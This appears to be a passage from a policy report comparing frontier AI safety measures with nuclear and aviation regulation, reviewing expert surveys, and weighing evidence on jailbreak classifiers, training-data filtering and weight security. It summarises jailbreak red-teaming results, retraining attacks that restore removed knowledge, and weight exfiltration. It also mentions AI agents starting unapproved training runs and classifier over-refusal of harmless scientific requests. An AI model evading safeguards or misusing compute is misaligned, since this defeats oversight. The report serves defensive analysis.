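The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* tells organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes. The government will assess agencies against both those obligations and the new framework next year, but it has not set a date for making the new framework compulsory.

### Cost and the US nuclear backfit rule

Australia made its measures compulsory without formally testing whether each was worth the money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to apply such a test to many of its demands on existing plants. A "backfit" is a change to a licensed plant's equipment, procedures or organisation that results from a new NRC demand. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, determines when the NRC may require one.

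Under the version that the NRC adopted in 1988, it must require any measure necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, whatever the cost. If several methods would give adequate protection, the plant's owner can normally choose the cheapest. A measure that goes beyond adequate protection has to pass two tests: it must bring a substantial increase in overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. (The NRC can also skip the cost analysis when it is making a plant comply with existing rules.)

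The division comes from a court case. In 1985 the NRC adopted a version of the rule that left unclear whether cost could affect what counted as adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the NRC to consider cost when setting or enforcing adequate protection, but did allow it for measures that went further. The court struck down the whole rule because it was ambiguous, and in 1989 it upheld the NRC's rewritten version.

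A simplified example shows how the cost test works. Suppose that an accident would expose the public to a total radiation dose of 1 million person-rem (the average dose in rem multiplied by the number of people exposed). A new valve would cut the chance of this accident by 1 in 100,000 per year for 20 years. The expected reduction in dose is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 20, or 200 person-rem. In 1995 the NRC set the value of avoiding one person-rem at $2,000, a figure it later raised. At $2,000, the valve's health benefit is $400,000 before discounting. A full analysis would add other benefits, such as avoided damage to property, and compare the total with the cost of the valve.

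The category a regulator assigns to a safety measure can decide whether it becomes mandatory. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare backup equipment for keeping fuel cool in an extreme event. It classed this as necessary for adequate protection, so the order did not have to pass a cost test. NRC staff also wanted some reactors to fit filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent gas during an accident. They conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, but argued that other benefits justified the filters. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters and asked for further study, and in 2015 they dropped the proposal.

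The NRC has never defined "adequate protection" numerically, so the rule gives it a good deal of discretion. A regulator under pressure could use that discretion to be stricter or more lenient. The rule may also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

### Scoring measures against past crashes

In 1996 two crashes of US airliners killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions, formed in the late 1990s and adopted a similar goal.

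Its analysts went through past accidents, identified what had gone wrong in each and proposed measures that might have prevented it. They gave each measure three scores from 0 to 6. "Power" was how well the measure would have prevented the accident if everything had worked as intended. "Confidence" was how likely people and equipment were to perform that way. "Applicability" was how often the same problem would come up in future flights. The formula was:

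effectiveness = power × (confidence ÷ 6) × (applicability ÷ 6)

A training course with a power of 5, a confidence of 3 and an applicability of 6 would score 5 × 0.5 × 1, or 2.5. A cockpit warning with the same power and applicability but a confidence of 6 would score 5. The formula favours measures that do not depend on people remembering what to do.

A second group then scored feasibility, considering technical, financial, operational, scheduling, regulatory and social obstacles, and combined this with effectiveness to decide what to pursue. This is the only list described so far that included feasibility in its ranking. The scores were still expert judgements, but experts had to make them about particular accidents, so they are easier to challenge than a general impression that a measure is useful.

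Most of the chosen measures were voluntary. Airlines changed their procedures and training, and manufacturers changed their designs, because they had helped choose the measures and agreed to carry them out. Other measures became law. One early choice was a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring it on airliners, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft.

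The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. No crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person from February 2009 until January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

Safety improved greatly under a largely voluntary programme, but this record does not establish how much of the improvement the programme caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and there was no comparison group of similar airlines that stayed out. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few bad years at the start of a period, or good ones at the end, can change the rate considerably. The evidence for the ground-warning system is somewhat stronger, because the type of crash it targets became rare once airlines had fitted it, although better maps and navigation arrived in the same years.

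### Failure data, revision and checks

All three systems had records of failures to learn from. US nuclear plants must report significant safety events to the NRC, even when nobody is hurt. In aviation, an independent board investigates crashes, and airlines also share data from ordinary flights, which can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. ASD learns from cyber intrusions, although government bodies fail to report many of them. A frontier AI list would need similarly well-documented failures, including near misses, or whoever writes it would have to guess which measures would have helped.

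Each system also had a permanent body that could change the requirements. ASD changed them most freely, but its revisions made compliance figures hard to compare from year to year. The NRC has to justify many new demands, which protects plant owners from sudden costs but can delay or block a useful measure. The aviation team could add measures by agreement, though it needed the FAA to bind an airline that refused.

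The biggest difference was in the checks on compliance. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants and can close an unsafe plant. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The FAA can ground an airliner that lacks required equipment, but it has less power over voluntary measures. Australia had the clearest list of the three but relied mostly on departments to grade their own compliance. Auditors found that some of those grades were wrong.

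## Which measures do AI experts rank highest?

Records of failures are less complete for frontier AI than for aviation, so researchers have mostly asked experts which safety measures they expect to work. In two surveys, experts ranked outside audits and risk assessments at or near the top. A third group of experts, which judged laws and policies, ranked mandatory audits near the bottom.

### A survey in which nearly everyone agreed

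In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Seven practices tied for the highest agreement, at 98%. They included risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits, in which a body independent of the developer examines its models.

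The survey shows which practices are uncontroversial, but it can't produce a shortlist, because respondents could agree with all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. A respondent can support audits in general, for example, without deciding who pays for them or what happens when a model fails one. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or at most 22 seconds for each of the 30 compulsory statements.

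### 27 measures, four risks

The next survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), made experts choose from a list of 27 measures drawn from earlier literature. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 took part, including 29 who specialised in AI safety. The others worked on AI in connection with critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

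Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN harm, and harmful bias. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Then they picked the ten measures they thought would together reduce risk the most.

All 76 experts rated all four risks, so most ratings came from people who did not specialise in the risk they were rating. For instance, only 12 worked on CBRN risks.

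Uuk and colleagues chose eight priority measures using two criteria: more than 40% of respondents put the measure in their top ten, and more than half agreed that it would be effective against each of the four risks. The ranges below run from the lowest agreement for any of the four risks to the highest.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Put it in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% | 64% |
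| Reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 54% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 49% |
| Thresholds, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% | 45% |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests its models | 63–83% | 45% |
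| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 42% |

Respondents' comments help explain the results. Many compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation, and several wanted it to include near misses. Respondents liked audits because an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem, though they worried that auditors lack standard methods. Several distrusted a company's own risk assessments because the company usually wants to release the model.

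### How the selection rules shaped the list

Each respondent accounts for 1.3 percentage points in this survey, so small gaps mean little. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessments are one vote apart. Releasing powerful models in stages and balancing investment in safety against investment in capabilities also meet both criteria on the published figures. Thirty-one people put each of these two measures in their top ten, compared with 32 for filtering, so the list could as easily have had ten measures as eight.

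The requirement to work against all four risks had a larger effect. Advanced information security, which protects a model from theft, also got 31 votes. Around two thirds of respondents thought it would reduce CBRN risks, but only 36% thought it would reduce bias, so it missed the list. Limits on model capabilities missed it for the same reason, as 75% thought they would reduce CBRN risks but only 33% thought they would reduce bias.

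This rule favours general-purpose measures over specialised ones. That makes sense for the AI Act, which covers all four risks, but it is a poor rule for a shortlist aimed at catastrophes, because a measure that protects against one catastrophe should not be dropped for doing nothing about other risks.

### Ideal conditions and few people from industry

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. This let respondents focus on the measure itself, but it excluded many of the reasons measures fail. It is like judging seat belts in the late 1960s as if everyone wore them, when most American drivers did not.

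Organisations can fall just as far short of what they are required to do. In Australia, most government bodies failed to fully implement compulsory cybersecurity measures. Some respondents to the AI survey also commented that the effectiveness of the safety measures depended on large "ifs" about implementation and checking.

Worse conditions probably weaken some measures more than others. A filter the developer has already built may keep working under a weak regulator, while an audit may become a formality if the developer picks the auditor and nobody reads the result. The assumption may therefore have changed the measures' ranking as well as raising their ratings.

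The second limit is that only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues invited about 52 people from industry, and roughly one in nine took part, compared with more than one in four of the invited academics and non-profit staff.

The 2023 survey suggests that more industry respondents would not have lowered the ratings. Twenty-five of its 51 respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they agreed with the practices more than academics or people from civil society did. They seemed less keen on some practices that would constrain them, such as notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, although that difference was not statistically significant. The shortage of industry respondents probably matters most for practical questions, such as how long an audit takes, what it disrupts and which measures a company could carry out next month.

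The survey also provides little evidence about feasibility. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure includes everyone who did not choose "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and some of them doubted that anyone can yet predict a model's risks before training it.

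The researchers also did not ask about cost. They warn that an expert who agrees that a measure would work is not necessarily endorsing it, because the expert may still consider it too expensive or too intrusive to adopt.

### A panel that doubted compulsory audits

RAND, an American research institute, got very different answers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on a panel of 24 US experts in AI technology and policy that met online in January and February 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see the group's anonymised answers between rounds.

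Over three rounds, the panel judged 11 categories of law and policy that might push developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The two it rated most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Those it rated least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what with AI.

"Most promising" is a relative ranking, because the panel considered the desirability and feasibility of most of the categories uncertain. By the final round, it had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. It also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that do not need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for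 flaws in AI systems.

### Why the two groups disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the two groups answered different questions. The 2024 respondents judged what an audit would do if the law required it and everyone did their job. The RAND panel judged whether requiring audits was a promising policy, so it had to consider whether such a law would pass and work as intended.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose compulsory audits would cut a risk by 30% but have a 5% chance of becoming law. Their expected reduction in risk is 1.5%. A voluntary standard that would cut the risk by only 4% but has an 80% chance of being adopted has an expected reduction of 3.2%. An expert could, without contradiction, rate the audits as far more effective and the voluntary standard as more promising.

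The two groups also used "feasible" differently. In the 2024 survey, a measure was infeasible if the science or technology was not mature enough to carry it out robustly. The feasibility of a law depends much more on politics and on whether an agency has the staff to enforce it. Third-party audits can easily be technically feasible while a law requiring them is not.

The samples also differed. About 41% of the 2024 respondents lived in the United States, and many of the others lived in the EU or the UK. The RAND panel was entirely American and met in the first weeks of an administration that had just revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety. It had only 24 members, so a few unusual choices of expert could have affected its results.

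These differences do not explain everything, because the RAND panel questioned whether strict rules were desirable, not only whether they were feasible. Some members may therefore have opposed such rules even if Congress could pass them, plausibly because they did not expect a competent regulator. The 2024 respondents had to assume one. If that is the reason, the two groups disagree about regulators rather than audits, and evidence on how existing audits perform would help to settle the question.

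The two groups have fairly similar views on disclosure and differ mainly on whether the law should require it. The RAND panel favoured rewarding developers for finding and revealing risks, and the 2024 respondents gave incident reporting the highest agreement for three of the four risks.

Some later events fit the RAND panel's expectations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent and pending state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports that AI executives agreed at the White House to voluntary precautions, including independent audits and broader board oversight. Developers are evidently willing to promise audits, but this does not show that voluntary audits reduce risk as much as compulsory ones, particularly if a company can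 cancel them when the results look bad.

### A list that starts from a threat

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is based on a two-day workshop for 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and government. The group began with the danger that AI agents will take over most of the work of developing AI. They worked out the ways this could lead to harm and looked for safeguards that would block each one, rather than rating a list of measures.

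It settled on four safeguards for developers:

- **Understanding:** know in detail how the company trains and tests its models and makes sure that they are safe, even when AI does much of this work.
- **Detection:** be able to spot AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved.
- **Disclosure:** quickly tell the home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
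- **Security:** stop outsiders, staff and AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. The other two should be in place before agents can, with little computing power and little human help, rapidly improve AI systems to the point of causing catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company would have to start before it reached either point.

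This approach has the advantage that anyone can check its reasoning. The second safeguard fails if agents can misuse a company's computers without triggering its detection tools, and an engineer can test whether they can. The 2024 survey did not list monitoring a developer's own AI agents as a separate measure, so its respondents could not have ranked it highly.

The disadvantage is that the list's value depends on how accurately it describes the threat. It doesn't cover bias or election interference, and the group calls the routes to rapid improvement speculative. The group also didn't estimate how much risk each safeguard removes. "Bare minimum" reflects general agreement among 20 people, not a calculation that three safeguards would be too few.

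### A list that starts from support

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, chose the eight proposals in *The Elite Eight* (2025) because it considered them both effective and popular enough to be feasible. The title and the number of proposals come from the last eight teams in a college basketball tournament, so the number is arbitrary.

Three of the eight would put duties mainly on developers: independent national security audits of the most capable models before release, published risk management frameworks, and reports to the government when hackers break in. A fourth would require developers to join the government's AI emergency exercises. The other four are tasks for the government: helping companies secure their models, funding research into how AI models work, enforcing export controls on chips, and preserving the expertise of NIST, the US standards agency. These four may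 be good ideas, but they could not go on a list of duties for developers.

Political support matters because a measure can't protect anyone unless legislators vote for it. However, the evidence here often shows support for something milder than the measure itself. For compulsory audits, the Center for AI Policy cites Anthropic's view that the federal government needs strong testing capabilities, and an industry body's call for the government to keep supporting national security tests. Neither is an endorsement of requiring a company to pass a test before it releases a model. For compulsory breach reports, it cites Google's support for more sharing of information about threats, but a company can favour that and still oppose a duty to report its own failures.

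### Which measures recur

The table compares the seven practices that had the highest agreement in the 2023 survey with the three other lists. It leaves out the government's own tasks, except security, and a few items that appear only once.

| Measure | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues | Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits or tests of models | Yes | Yes | Only as an option for governments | Yes |
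| Reporting of incidents or new dangers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring or filtering of how models are used | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the company's own agents | No |
| Risk assessments before release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection of models against theft | No | No | Yes | Yes, with government help |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published risk management frameworks | No | No | No | Yes |

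Audits, reporting and monitoring do best, each with a clear place on three lists. A measure marked "no" often missed a list only narrowly. In 2023, for example, respondents strongly supported incident reporting and protection against espionage, but seven other practices scored higher.

Measures with the same label also differ in what they require. The reporting duty in the 2024 survey covers incidents, near misses and security threats. The workshop's version covers catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The Center for AI Policy's version covers only break-ins by outside hackers. A legislator who wanted to require reporting because all three lists recommend it would still have to choose which of these duties to impose.

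The lists are not independent either. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys. One criterion for including a measure in the 2024 survey was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks, so their agreement with it is less surprising.

### What expert agreement is worth

The 87% of experts who agree that audits would reduce a risk may expect reductions of any size. A measure that every expert expected to cut a risk by 1% would get 100% agreement. A measure that 60% expected to halve the risk, and the rest expected to have no effect, would rank far below it with 60% agreement, although its average expected effect would be 30 times as large. A measured effect, such as the 45% for seat belts, shows the size of the reduction.

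Experts also learn best when they find out quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. People who predict that a board risk committee will prevent an AI catastrophe don't get such a clear answer, so mistaken beliefs can last for years.

Adding more experts helps less than it seems to, because people in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. For 76 experts, that is about nine if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation among AI safety experts, but it is unlikely to be zero.

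Expert judgement is still worth using when there is little other evidence. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* notes that Delphi studies are common in nuclear safety and pandemic forecasting, where the worst events are too rare to provide useful statistics. Governments have the same problem with AI, because they can't wait for several catastrophes to learn which safety measures prevent them.

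Surveying experts is also a cheap way to decide what to test first. Only 9% of the 2024 respondents put "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) in their top ten, and commenters said that the methods were not robust. These responses are a reason not to require unlearning yet, but not a reason to stop researching it. Broad agreement may be enough to justify a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse, because a mistake would do little harm, but a rule that can halt a model's release needs better evidence.

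Researchers could also ask the same experts more specific questions. The largest recent panel, the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), rated risks rather than measures. A panel on measures could start with a specific scenario, as some of the 2024 respondents requested, such as a small group using a model to develop a pathogen. Each expert would estimate the group's chance of success with and without a given measure, first assuming perfect compliance and then assuming the compliance they expect. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show how much of the conflict between the 2024 survey and the RAND panel is about the measures and how much is about the people who would have to enforce them.

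## How well do technical safeguards against misuse work?

Experts widely expect some technical safeguards to work, and researchers have begun to test a few of them. Anthropic has measured how often classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, stop people from getting dangerous answers. Several teams have removed dangerous material from training data and tested the resulting models' knowledge. There is much less evidence on protecting a model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

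The experiments count blocked attempts or wrong answers on a test, but none shows how many real-world attacks or deaths a safeguard prevents.

### Classifiers that screen questions and answers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around this training. Developers can also add a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous, so that an attacker has to fool both models.

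*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If a new threat appears, staff can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

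The team invited 405 people to try to get past an early version and obtain answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version refused far more requests than later ones, which made it harder to beat but also less useful.

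The team then built a more practical version and ran automated tests using jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computing power this requires and compared four designs. A "serious failure" here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

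| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

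The probe applies a simple formula to numbers that the main model already calculates as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. In a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, which needs more.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computing used by the older classifiers, not of the computing used to run the model. If the older design added 23.7% to the model's computing, the newest adds a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison.

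The rebuilt version also refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, and the newest design refuses 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That fall is much smaller than the fall from the 0.38% recorded in 2025. Some of the refused requests are presumably dangerous, so the share wrongly refused is lower than 0.05%. But a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, and chemists and biologists would probably be affected more than most users. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

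The evidence that the newest design is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions changed between tests.

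More skilled attackers do better than these figures show. Nobody in the paid testing programme got the third design in the table to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts while reducing the model's capability by less than 5%.

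These results are compatible if classifiers stop most people but not a well-resourced expert. Stopping most people would still be useful, because Anthropic's main worry is that a model will give a novice an expert's abilities. But the "over 95% blocked" figure applies to a particular set of attacks, and the rate could be far lower for well-resourced experts.

### Large differences between companies

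Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models from four companies in July 2026. Their organisation, FAR.AI, has also tested classifiers for Anthropic. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

Of 500 jailbreaks that experts helped to design, 77% were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 46% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out some of the most powerful kinds of attack, so a model that scored zero may still be insecure. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described methods, already used by other developers, would have prevented the failures it did find, so a high score shows that a company has neglected known defences.

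A good result can also go out of date quickly. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), robustness improved markedly from one Anthropic model to the next, but a minor update then reversed most of the gain.

The gap between companies matters because a user can try another model when one refuses. If four equally capable models are available and only two have good classifiers, a determined user needs just a few more attempts to find one without, so the two classifiers may prevent very little harm. Adding good classifiers to the other two models could prevent much more. How much harm one developer's classifier prevents therefore depends on what competitors do, which is an argument for requiring every developer to have one.

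### Removing dangerous material from training data

A classifier is meant to block dangerous outputs, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The team wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons, so it filtered documents in two steps. A program kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove.

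The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data, then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because those are easier to guess. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects or common-sense reasoning.

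The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by retraining them on relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. This is a big improvement, but the longest retraining run took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a government or large company could do far more.

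Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and it adds none to each answer. The larger drawback may be lost knowledge. When used alone, the search for listed terms removed 9.4% of documents from the data for the final stage of training. Adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%, so almost half of the documents the search removed were apparently acceptable.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use a document someone gives it, even if it has never read about the subject. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, added after training, helped, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried. The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could give trusted scientists access to the missing material and withhold it from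 everyone else.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Models with 6.9 billion parameters are far smaller than frontier models, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it became more effective. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology. They tested removing individual tokens as well as the usual method of removing whole documents.

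After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the difference was about 30 times. Both differences grew with model size. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that models can combine harmless pieces of information to work out something dangerous, even if developers have removed every document that states it. More capable models should be better at this, so filtering training data may work less well on them. Rathi and Radford's results do not rule this out, because they measured how well small models predict text and answer questions, not how well a frontier model can reason its way to a missing fact.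 Testing this would require training a frontier model twice, with and without filtering, and no developer has published such a test.

Dangerous knowledge is also easier to remove in some subjects than in others. A developer can remove much of the specialised virology from a model without making it worse at most tasks. Cybersecurity is harder because the skills needed to attack a computer system are largely the same as those needed to write and defend it.

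Two newer methods may improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. To restore that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of a model and then delete that part. This method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and it worked better than filtering when documents were mislabelled. Neither method has a published test on a frontier model.

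*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that filtering pretraining data is the usual safeguard for models that work with biological sequences, although nobody had tested how well it resists retraining in such models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers of general-purpose models rely more on safeguards that they apply after release, because these are easier to implement and assess.

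### Protecting model weights from theft

Classifiers work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted copy, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the most widely used scale of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, says that they identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. They used this to define five levels of security, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises:

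| Level | What it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable organisations, such as leading intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, both companies can resist conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic said countering such states needed more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

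These levels are expert judgements about what a set of precautions should stop. No study shows that companies at level four have their weights stolen less often than companies at level three. Such a study would be very hard to do because there are only a few frontier developers, and no one would agree to weaken security at half of them for an experiment.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there are also no known cases to learn from. This is weak evidence that security is good because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never notice.

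The evidence therefore comes from other fields. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for level five, mostly cites US government rules on matters such as secure buildings, encryption equipment and the control of stray electronic signals. Governments have long used such precautions to keep secrets, and there is no obvious reason why they would fail in an AI data centre. But the weights of a popular model are harder to isolate than a secret document, because they must be loaded on many computers that handle public requests all day.

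Model weights are so large that limiting the rate of outgoing data can greatly slow their theft. Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but over three years at 10 kilobytes a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checks that would lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Engineers can test a limit on outgoing data directly, which is much easier than testing a company's security as a whole.

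No developer has published a running cost for weight security to compare with the 23.7% for classifiers. Bengio and colleagues expect closing the gaps to take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing the supply of hardware would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence on foreign hackers that governments have.

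Tighter security can also slow research, because fewer people can access the systems they need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that recommends only security level two for a model that could help someone build CBRN weapons. The developer's reason is that a higher level would probably slow innovation more than is justified. For a model that could automate AI research, the framework recommends level four, but says that the whole field must adopt it. If only one company pays for strong security, it may fall behind its competitors, and a legal requirement would reduce that problem.

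Even perfect protection of a model's weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can pass some of them on. A rival who learns them still needs time and many chips to train a model, so the theft does less immediate damage than the theft of finished weights.

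### Hosted and openly released models

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests. The developer can add classifiers to it, update them and ban users. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download the weights and run them without the classifiers. Protecting the weights from theft then serves no purpose, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

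Filtering is the only one of the three safeguards that still helps after an open release. The usual alternative is unlearning, but *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Some evidence comes from the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, on which it used several protective techniques. The company reported that, in its own tests, versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability.

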